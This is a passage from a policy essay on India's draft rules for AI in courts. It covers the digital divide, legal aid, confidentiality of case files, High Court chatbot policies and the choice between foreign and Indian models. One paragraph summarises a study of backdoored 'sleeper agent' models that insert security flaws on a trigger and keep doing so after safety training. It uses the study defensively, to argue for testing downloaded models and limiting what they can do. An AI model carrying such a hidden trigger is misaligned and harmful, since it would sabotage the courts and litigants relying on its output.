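| Sent a message with a file attached | 67.2% | 50.9% | 79.1% | 65.8% |
| Own a mobile phone | 80.7% | 48.4% | 90.0% | 71.8% |
| Own a smartphone (calculated) | 64% | 37% | 80% | 62% |

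Much of this gap does not show up in household figures. About 83% of rural households have internet access at home, but only 37% of rural women own a smartphone. A woman who wants to ask a court chatbot about a protection order against her husband may have to borrow his phone.

The health survey found somewhat higher phone ownership among women, at 63.6% nationally and 77.6% in cities, according to The News Minute's *Women's internet use nearly doubles but access gaps remain*. The survey covers only women aged 15 to 49 and so leaves out the older women who are least likely to have a phone. Even in Gujarat, one of the richer states, only 54.3% of rural women use the internet, compared with 81.3% of urban women, The Wire reports.

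Many people also can't read the answers. Literacy among people aged seven and over was 88.9% in cities and 77.5% in rural areas in 2023–24, according to survey figures in The Tribune's *India's literacy scorecard marked by persistent inequalities*. MyIndMakers' *Mizoram, Lakshadweep lead as India's literacy rate reaches 80.9%* reports literacy rates from the same survey of 87.2% for men, 74.6% for women and 74.3% for Bihar overall.

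These numbers are a reason to choose a phone line over an app. About 76% of rural women had used a mobile phone in the previous three months, while 58% had used the internet. A system that answers ordinary calls in the caller's language would therefore reach many people whom a written chatbot can't, including those who can't read.

### Help centres, Tele-Law and translated judgments

India already has several ways of bringing court services to people who are offline. Staff at eSewa Kendras, which are help centres in court buildings, look up cases, file documents electronically and explain procedures. The eCourts project had opened more than 1,800 centres by 2025 and plans 4,400. The centres help people who struggle with forms and screens, but villagers still have to travel to the court to use them.

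In India, the government started Tele-Law in 2017. A person goes to a village service centre, where an operator connects them to a lawyer by phone or video for free advice. By mid-2025 the government had counted about 11 million consultations, roughly 40% of them with women. Organiser's *Centre Launches DISHA 2.0* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government launched a new phase of the wider access-to-justice programme that includes Tele-Law. Tele-Law gives advice but doesn't provide a lawyer for a trial. It may also suit a land dispute better than a complaint of domestic violence, because the operator is often a neighbour.

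By late 2024 the Supreme Court had published more than 36,000 of its judgments in Hindi and about 42,000 in 17 other Indian languages, an average of about 2,500 each. Hindi readers therefore had roughly 14 times as many judgments as the average for the other languages. Mohanty (2026) reports in *Tech, AI must help make justice more accessible* that Chief Justice Surya Kant told German judges in August 2026 that India uses AI to translate judgments into 16 languages. The Constitution lists 22 languages, and many people speak languages that aren't on the list, such as Bhojpuri, which had about 50 million speakers in the 2011 census.

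Translated Supreme Court judgments help lawyers, students and journalists, but most litigants have a case in a district court and need to read their own order. If translation is meant to improve access, a bail order from last week should be translated before a constitutional judgment from 1985. Someone also has to check the translation.

Surya Kant also mentioned a conversational interface through which people can ask about procedures and the status of their cases. There is little public evidence on who uses it or who visits the help centres. The Tele-Law figures are better because they record the sex of the people advised, but they don't show whether the advice solved the problem. Courts could ask a sample of users how far they had travelled, whether they own a smartphone and whether they got what they came for. India Justice Report's *National Factsheet* (2025) notes that court technology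 has depended on the local power supply, bandwidth and hardware, so a listed help centre may be unable to help anyone on a given day.

### What the law requires

In *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, decided in April 2025, the Supreme Court held that digital access is part of the right to life and liberty under article 21. Prasun, who survived an acid attack, could not open a bank account because the online identity check required her to blink. The court issued 20 directions, including one to provide other ways to prove that an applicant is a live person. It also said that the state must make digital services inclusive for rural people, the elderly, the poor and linguistic minorities.

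The directions concern identity checks and don't bind court registries, but a High Court that put an essential service behind a similar barrier would have trouble defending it. The ruling therefore gives Chandrachud's fourth test some legal support, though it doesn't settle how a court should comply. A court might respond to a right to digital access by improving its website when many of its users would prefer an open counter.

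Regulation 13 of the Supreme Court of India's draft comes closest to the fourth test. It requires AI in courts to promote inclusivity and expand equitable access to justice, with "specific attention" to avoiding new or wider digital divides. The benefits should extend fairly to rural, poor and linguistically diverse communities.

Neither this regulation nor the parts of Regulation 19 that permit chatbots and accessibility tools set a measurable standard. A court could give specific attention to the digital divide at a meeting and still launch an app that half the district can't use. The draft's list of what an impact assessment must cover before approval also omits access. Access arguably belongs in the assessment anyway, because the draft defines an ethical impact assessment as an evaluation against all its general principles, including Regulation 13, but a busy committee will probably work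 from the list.

This would be easy to fix, because the draft gives each approving authority six months from the start date to prescribe a standard format for the assessment. The format could include questions on how many expected users lack a smartphone, what those people will do instead, how long that takes, and how well the tool works in each language of the district.

Regulation 6(2) is firmer because it forbids courts from deploying AI that introduces or amplifies bias on grounds including language, disability and economic status. But a person shut out by an online service would first have to show that the exclusion counts as bias, and even then the special remedy in Regulation 52 wouldn't apply.

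### What the test should mean

Whether a tool passes this test depends on where and how a court deploys it, even more than with the other tests. The same chatbot may pass in a Delhi court with a staffed help desk next door and fail in a rural district where the nearest desk is 60 kilometres away. A national body therefore can't certify that a tool passes. Each High Court would have to check, probably district by district.

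Chandrachud can't have meant this test literally, because it would also exclude tools he recommends. A program that checks filings for defects works inside the registry and doesn't reach any litigants, so it would fail. Since a tool must pass all five tests, the program would then have no place in the courtroom.

Prokerala words the condition as "wider access to justice", which avoids this problem but is too loose. Almost anything that speeds up a court widens access in some sense, so almost any supplier would pass.

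A better reading is that people without digital access must be able to get the same service another way, without extra cost or a significantly longer wait, and must be no worse off than before courts adopted the tool. A defect checker normally passes. A chatbot that saves city lawyers a phone call also passes, even though it helps people who are online more, because banning it would do nothing for everyone else. The chatbot could still conflict with Regulation 13, which refers to not widening digital divides.

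The condition about waiting matters because places on a hearing list are limited. Suppose 60 petitions reach a court each day, half of them on paper, and the court can list 40. If the registry picks them without regard to format, about 20 of the 40 will be paper petitions. If an AI checker clears the electronic petitions within an hour while clerks need a day for the paper ones, the 30 electronic petitions are listed first and only ten places remain for paper. The checker has then halved paper filers' chance of a prompt hearing, even though it never handles their petitions. The court could keep the checker and pass the test by scanning paper petitions on arrival or by reserving half the places for them.

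An online-only service fails this test. If a High Court issued certified copies of orders only through an app, more than 40% of rural women would have to find someone to get the copies for them, judging by how many had not recently used the internet. Adding a help centre at the courthouse would let the service pass only if the centre were free and about as quick as the old counter. Private agents already charge people for filling in forms, and an app without a counter would bring them more customers.

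Speech recognition is harder to judge. A witness needs no device, because the microphone is in the courtroom, but the system may not transcribe her speech accurately. *LAHAJA* (Javed et al., 2024) tested speech recognition on 12.5 hours of Hindi from 132 speakers in 83 districts. Existing open-source and commercial systems did poorly. The researchers' own model did better, but it was less accurate for speakers from the north-east and south of India, especially when they used many names and specialised terms, which are common in testimony. Newer systems are probably better, but a court should measure how much a system's accuracy varies between speakers before relying on it.

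An average error rate can hide this difference. Suppose a program gets 8% of words wrong for nine out of ten witnesses and 30% wrong for the tenth, who speaks a local dialect. The average is 10.2%, so the program would meet a limit of 12%. But in 2,000 words of testimony, the program would make 160 errors for each of the first nine witnesses and 600 for the tenth. A typist may do better to start again than to correct 600 errors, and a typist in a hurry will miss some of them.

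The fourth test should therefore require a tool to reach everyone it affects and to work about equally well for all of them. Regulation 6(2) partly supports this by naming language as a ground of bias, so the draft is more useful than the speech on this point. A court could set the limit separately for each language and major dialect, and call a stenographer when the program exceeds it.

### Machines for the poor and lawyers for the rich

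Jagran reports that Chandrachud said India spends only 6.46 rupees per person a year on legal aid, which wouldn't buy a cup of tea. The figure is from the India Justice Report 2025, and ThePrint's *Only 15 judges per million population in the country* (2025) reports it alongside the 182 rupees per person that India spends on the judiciary. Doubling legal aid would therefore cost about 3.5% of the judiciary's budget.

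The figure is probably for the financial year 2022–23. For 1.4 billion people, that is about 904 crore rupees (9.04 billion), and governments allocated 1,086 crore to legal aid that year, according to the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi. Spending has likely risen since. *India's 11 richest states allocate only 4% of budget for police, judiciary* (Paliath, 2025) puts legal aid in those states at about 10 rupees per person in 2024–25, though this is the amount budgeted, not spent.

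Spending per person also varies widely between states. Sikkim spends 109 rupees and Tripura 59, while sixteen states, including most of the large ones, spend less than 10, according to Common Cause's *Is Legal Aid Working for the Poor?* (2025). Some of the available money also goes unused. Vajiram & Ravi reports that the share of funds used from the National Legal Services Authority (NALSA), which runs legal aid nationally, fell from 75% to 59% between 2017–18 and 2022–23.

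Because legal aid is so scarce, a government might be tempted to give poor people a chatbot and leave lawyers to those who can pay. In *Supreme Court AI rules*, Sahdev (2026) fears that human attention will become a luxury for the rich. He was writing mainly about banks, insurers and employers, and he praised the draft Regulations for leaving judgment to humans. But even with a human judge, a litigant could have only a machine to help her prepare her case.

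For many people, though, the alternative to help from a machine is no help at all. In *LADC scheme removal*, Varghese and Menon cite research that only 7.91% of undertrials admitted to prison between 2016 and 2019 used the legal aid they were entitled to. A man who has never met a lawyer would gain from a voice service that explains the charge and tells him how to ask for one. Richer litigants' lawyers will use AI, so denying it to the poor would widen the gap between rich and poor litigants.

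The danger is that AI becomes an excuse for having fewer people in legal aid, which is already losing them for other reasons. The number of paralegal volunteers, trained local people who help others find legal help, fell by 38% in five years, and only a third of those trained are deployed, according to Common Cause's *National Deficit and Good News*. The India Justice Report describes local legal advice centres as "all but defunct". Varghese and Menon report that in 2026 NALSA decided to end its scheme of full-time defence lawyers for poor prisoners, after complaints that it threatened young lawyers' livelihoods.

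In December 2026, NALSA launched 8,053 legal services clinics in village councils across Bihar (LiveLaw, *NALSA Launches 8,053 Legal Services Clinics In Bihar Gram Panchayats*, 2026). Clinics like these would be a good place to use AI. A volunteer with a tablet could use it to find a case, translate an order or draft an application, and the villager would need neither a phone nor the ability to read. The volunteer could also notice that the villager is frightened or has brought an eviction notice with a deadline only days away.

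A chatbot should refer such people to a lawyer. If a caller mentions an arrest, violence at home, an eviction or a deadline, the system could book a Tele-Law consultation during the call. NALSA could then publish how many callers spoke to a lawyer and how long they waited. If chatbot use rises while the number of people with lawyers falls, the objection is correct, and the money should go to lawyers first.

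## Fifth test: court data stays secure and under Indian control

According to Jha, Chandrachud's fifth test would protect sensitive court data through secure systems and sovereign databases. Security and sovereignty are different. Hackers can break into a server in Delhi, and a court can run a foreign AI model on its own computers without sending any data abroad. For litigants, who can read their files and what those people may do with them matter more than where the software's developers live.

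### Five aims in one test

The test combines five aims: security against intrusion, privacy for the people in a case, storage within India, ownership of data and tools, and reliance on Indian-built models.

Courts need security because they hold the addresses of protected witnesses, companies' trade secrets and search warrants the police have not yet carried out. Indian control does little to keep intruders out. The US federal courts run their own electronic filing system, which holds sealed documents, and in August 2025 they acknowledged cyberattacks on it. A large foreign cloud company may well have better security staff than a High Court.

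People who have permission to use the system can also violate privacy. For example, a registry clerk could look up a neighbour's divorce, and better security against outsiders would not prevent it.

Storing data in India is meant to let Indian judges enforce their orders against whoever holds it. But location is a weak guarantee of Indian control, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Mumbai.

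Ownership determines who can reuse the data and who keeps the tool when a contract ends. A supplier that improves its translation program with thousands of corrected court translations gains a valuable product that the court may then have to pay to use. Chandrachud raised a similar concern in his 2018 dissent in the case on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. He objected that a foreign company owned the biometric software and that its contract allowed it access to personal data.

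The main argument for Indian-built models is that foreign providers can cut off access to theirs. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them after Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. A court that relied on a foreign service for its transcripts could lose access over a dispute that had nothing to do with Indian law. Indian developers also have more reason to work on Odia or Bhojpuri than a company in California does.

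Prokerala reports that Chandrachud called for sovereign legal databases and India-developed AI models. Only the databases appear in Jha's list of tests, so a model probably doesn't fail just for being foreign. The Pioneer's *Considerable emphasis on Swadeshi jurisprudence* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant expressed a similar ambition in June, telling an Oxford audience that India was exploring an indigenous AI ecosystem for its judiciary. "Swadeshi" means "of one's own country" and is associated with the boycott of British goods during the independence movement.

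An official database of judgments is the more useful of Chandrachud's two proposals. In 2023, while he was Chief Justice, the Supreme Court opened a free online edition of its law reports. A national version covering every court would make it possible to automatically check citations from both Indian and foreign models.

A national database of case files would be much riskier, because it would put the most private material in one place. Indian control of court data should mean control by the courts, because the government is a party to a large share of the cases and one of its agencies, the National Informatics Centre, develops much of the courts' software.

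### A case file in a public chatbot

Suppose a judge pastes a 14-year-old witness's statement into a public chatbot and asks for a summary. The browser encrypts the text and sends it to the provider's servers, often in another country, which decrypt it so the model can process it. The provider normally saves both the statement and the summary in the judge's chat history, and its staff or contractors may read some conversations to investigate abuse or check quality.

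Deleting the chat may not remove it at once. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered it to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased. The order applied for about four months. During that time, OpenAI could have had to keep an Indian child's statement because of a lawsuit between two American companies.

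Training the model is a separate step from summarising the statement, and the provider's terms determine whether it may use the conversation for training. Consumer terms often allow this unless the user opts out, while business terms usually exclude it.

If the provider does train on the statement, it can't simply delete the text from the model afterwards, because training spreads the text's effect across billions of numbers. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Carlini and colleagues, showed that attackers could recover names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early language model. Some of the recovered text had appeared in only one training document. Any particular witness statement is unlikely to resurface, but the child's family has no way to check whether theirs will.

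Removing names from a question doesn't always make it safe to put to a chatbot. If a judge asks the night before a verdict whether a court can convict on a child's word alone, the question identifies nobody but may reveal how the judge is thinking. Regulation 20(1)(i) of the Supreme Court of India's draft prohibits any use of AI that may compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations. That risk is a good reason to give judges a private research tool, even for pure questions of law.

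### What the High Courts forbid

Three High Courts have restricted public chatbots, and their rules differ in what they target. Kerala's policy of July 2025 restricts which tools can be used. SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) explains that the policy distinguishes AI tools in general from "Approved AI Tools", which the High Court or the Supreme Court has vetted. District court judges and staff must avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek unless those services are on the approved list, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. The policy, which also covers interns and law clerks, aims to keep personal identifiers and privileged communications confidential. Violations can lead to disciplinary action, according to a university database's summary of the Kerala High Court's *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District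 Judiciary*.

The Gujarat High Court's AI policy bars anyone from entering confidential or personal case data into a public AI tool and treats a breach as misconduct, according to Scroll's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making*. Prasad (2026) reports in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* that the court released the policy, which allows AI for research assistance, translation and administration, on 4 April 2026.

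News Arena (2026) reports that the Punjab and Haryana High Court, in a letter of 6 April, told district judges to stop judicial officers from using tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to write judgments or do legal research. Three years earlier, a judge of the same High Court had consulted ChatGPT in a bail case.

| What a district judge does | Kerala | Gujarat | Punjab and Haryana |
|---|---|---|---|
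| Asks ChatGPT a general question of law | Forbidden | Apparently allowed, if someone verifies the answer | Forbidden |
| Pastes a witness statement into ChatGPT to translate it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear, as the letter concerns judgments and research |
| Translates the statement with a tool the High Court has approved | Allowed, with verification | Allowed, with verification | Unclear |

Gujarat's rule fits the fifth test best because it prohibits the act that exposes a litigant. Kerala's is easier to enforce because a judge doesn't have to decide whether a document is confidential. The Punjab and Haryana letter seems to deal mainly with invented citations, and its reported wording might not stop a clerk from uploading a medical report for translation.

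None of these rules will work well unless judges have a good alternative to public AI tools. An overworked judge who has a safe tool has much less reason to use a public one on her phone. On the day of Chandrachud's speech, Justice Prathiba M. Singh of the Delhi High Court told another conference that courts need dedicated AI platforms because they can't upload confidential files to public ones, according to Bar and Bench's *Develop dedicated AI platforms for courts to protect confidentiality*.

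### Puttaswamy and the 2023 data protection law

In *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine Supreme Court judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. Chandrachud wrote the lead opinion for himself and three colleagues. He held that any state interference with privacy must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. He also recognised people's interest in controlling information about themselves and urged the government to create a data protection regime.

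A High Court that sent case files to a chatbot company would struggle to meet these requirements. Saving judges' time is a legitimate aim, but an internal circular may not be a sufficient legal basis. Sharing the files would also be hard to justify as proportionate if a model on the court's own servers could do the work. *Puttaswamy* protects people against the Indian state too, so an Indian-run system isn't automatically acceptable.

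Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. Under the timetable the government announced in November 2025, its main duties take effect in May 2027. Section 17 exempts courts from most of the Act when they need to process personal data for a judicial function. Two duties still apply to them in such cases. They must take reasonable security measures, and they are responsible for what their contractors do with the data.

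Much of the exemption is sensible. A man accused of fraud shouldn't be able to withdraw his consent and have the court erase his file. But the exemption also frees courts from any limits the government places on sending data abroad and from the duty to tell people about a data breach. Judicial work does not seem to require either of these.

The exemption covers only necessary processing, and a court would find it hard to argue that it needed to paste a file into a public chatbot. Still, Regulation 47 of the draft, which requires court AI systems to comply with the Act, protects litigants less than it seems to. Their protection has to come mainly from the draft's other rules.

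Those rules don't deal with breach notices either. Under Regulation 46(6), a supplier must report a breach to the authority that approved its system, but nothing requires anyone to tell the people affected. A woman who has moved to escape a violent husband needs to know within hours if her new address has leaked. The final text should require the court to tell affected people directly.

### What the draft requires of courts and suppliers

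Regulation 10 promises "the highest standard of protection" for sensitive judicial data, and Regulation 48 contains most of the detail. Such data may not go to an external system without express written authorisation from the Apex Body or the relevant AI Committee. An external system is any server, software or network that the court or that authority doesn't own, manage or directly control. The rule depends on who controls the system, not where it is, so it applies equally to a private server in Pune and one in Virginia. It should also apply to a government server that the court doesn't manage, which should reassure people suing the government.

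The draft doesn't specify when an authority should grant permission, so even a general authorisation for "translation services" would comply. Each authorisation should at least name the supplier, the kinds of documents and the date by which the supplier must delete them.

The definition of sensitive judicial data is also ambiguous. It includes personal information about parties, witnesses and lawyers, along with other case information "the unauthorised disclosure of which may cause harm". If the harm condition applies only to the other information, every party's name is sensitive, and a judge would need written permission to put a published judgment into an outside research tool. DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026), a summary by an Indian data security industry body, applies the condition to personal data too, which is a more workable reading.

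Regulation 46(4) lists terms that every AI contract must include. Any system that processes sensitive data must run on the court's premises or on a "sovereign cloud", and suppliers may not retrain or modify a model with court data unless the AI Committee approves in writing. The draft does not define "sovereign cloud". An American company could open a data centre in Hyderabad, hire only Indian staff and call the result a sovereign cloud, while remaining subject to orders from American authorities.

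The retraining rule covers even the judgments on a court's public website, because "court data" means anything a court generates or possesses. An Indian start-up with a court contract would need permission to train on those judgments, while a foreign company with no contract could download them freely. This makes it harder to build the Indian models that Chandrachud wants. The rule should exclude published judgments, except any that a court has to withdraw to protect someone's identity.

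DSCI's summary lists the court's ownership of its data and of AI outputs among the mandatory contract terms, but the draft only requires terms "governing" ownership, which could favour the supplier. Regulation 46(9) is stricter about tools developed with court data or resources, requiring that the court own them or have a permanent free licence. The court also needs the source code, because a licence to a program that nobody updates will soon be of little use.

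Personal data gets additional protection. Regulation 20(1)(a) forbids its use to train, test or refine any AI system without prior approval, and no chief justice may relax that rule. Regulation 48(4) requires courts to anonymise the data before training, but only as far as this doesn't compromise its usefulness, and developers will usually find more detailed data more useful. Removing names may not be enough, because a description such as "the only woman constable at the village police station" also identifies a person.

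### A foreign model at home and an Indian model abroad

The aims can conflict when a court chooses between an open-weight model from China and an Indian model that runs on an American company's cloud in Mumbai. The Chinese developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned, so the court can download the model and run it on its own servers.

| Aim | Chinese model on the court's servers | Indian model on an American cloud |
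|---|---|---|
| Security against intrusion | Depends on the court's own staff | Probably strong, if someone configures it well |
| Privacy | Good, if the court limits who can look | Depends on the conduct of two companies |
| Storage in India | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership | Court keeps its data and a working copy of the model | Court may lose the tool when the contract ends |
| Indian-built | No | Yes |

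The Chinese model protects litigants better because, if the court disconnects the servers from the internet, the developer receives nothing and can't switch the model off. The Indian model fits the label but leaves readable case files on another company's machines, at least while the model processes them.

A downloaded model can still contain hidden harmful behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A court should therefore test a foreign model carefully and give it no power to run programs or send messages. A person would still need to check its translations, since hidden training or ordinary error could distort them.

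Under the draft, the Chinese model avoids the limits on external transfers, but the rules on training data are an obstacle. The assessment before approval must cover the data's source and quality, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish in full. Regulation 14(2) also bans systems trained on unlawfully collected data. Courts in several countries are still deciding whether developers may train on copyrighted text without permission, so a strict reading of the ban could exclude nearly every large language model, including Indian ones.

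Courts can afford the hardware for a medium-sized model. At one byte per weight, a model with 105 billion weights needs 105 gigabytes of memory, which fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 of these chips. Yadav, in *CJI Surya Kant inaugurates Jharkhand High Court’s data centre*, reports that the High Court opened its own data centre in November 2026 at a cost of about 25 crore (250 million) rupees. At the same event, it launched Dragon, a speech-to-text program from a Microsoft-owned company. A court with its own data centre may still have good reason to run foreign software there.

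But building similar centres at all 25 High Courts would cost 625 crore rupees, more than ten times the roughly 54 crore that the current phase of the eCourts project set aside for AI and other new technology nationwide. The courts would also have 25 sites to defend. Surya Kant said at the opening that security also takes reliable backups, regular testing and trained staff. A few shared centres under the courts' joint control would probably be safer and cheaper.

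### Indian models and the cost of errors

Indian general-purpose models are well behind the leading ones. The strongest models are American, and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. In February 2026 Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company with government support, unveiled models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights that it had trained from scratch. Its earlier Sarvam-M was adapted from a French model, so an "Indian-built" model may have been trained from scratch or adapted from a foreign one.

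There is little evidence on how well AI models handle Indian law, and it dates quickly. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) tested models on questions from Indian professional and government exams. GPT-4o, already an old model by then, answered 76% of the legal questions correctly, and models did better in English than in Hindi. Exam questions don't show whether a model can summarise a messy trial record. There appears to be no public comparison of current Indian and foreign models on real court work.

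Indian developers are more competitive in speech and translation. AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, released the translation model IndicTrans2 in 2023 for all 22 languages listed in the Constitution. The speech model that beat commercial systems in the *LAHAJA* tests was also Indian. Speech and translation are also the tasks that courts most need and that most often involve sensitive files.

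The objection that a home-built tool may make more errors is strongest for legal research. If a foreign model gets 1% of its citations wrong and an Indian one 3%, the share of 20-citation orders with at least one false citation rises from 18% to 46%, before anybody checks. More litigants would have to go through repeated hearings, because one invented authority can void an order.

Courts rarely have to choose between accuracy and confidentiality, however, because they can run a strong foreign model on their own servers. To compare Indian and foreign models, they could give each the same 500 pages of testimony, hide which model produced which output and have reviewers count the serious mistakes. If the results are close, choosing the Indian tool is reasonable because courts could lose access to the foreign one. If the Indian tool is much worse, the government should support its developers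 with research grants rather than by having courts use it, since an error such as a mistranslated eviction order could harm a tenant.

### In-house audits

The draft's "in-house" audits may shut out independent scrutiny, depending on how Regulation 38(2) is read. DSCI reads it as keeping code and datasets from every external party. But the wording only forbids sharing them for an audit "outside the Court premises". An independent expert could apparently examine the system inside the courthouse, unless "in-house" also means that only court employees may conduct the audit. The final text should expressly allow outside experts to work on the premises.

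The secrecy has a purpose, since an auditor's laptop holding 10,000 case files would be an attractive target. But outsiders can learn a lot about a system without its code or the files. ProPublica found unequal error rates in COMPAS without seeing its formula.

A court could invite a university to write 200 fictional witness statements, half of which include an identification that the witness later withdraws, and count how often the AI summary leaves out the withdrawal. The university could publish the result without exposing any litigant's information.

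Tests with fictional files can't show whether a supplier secretly keeps copies of real ones. Someone has to inspect the system's logs and network connections to find that out. Regulation 48(5) requires cybersecurity audits at least once a year and doesn't say they must be in-house, so courts could hire outside security testers to do the inspection.
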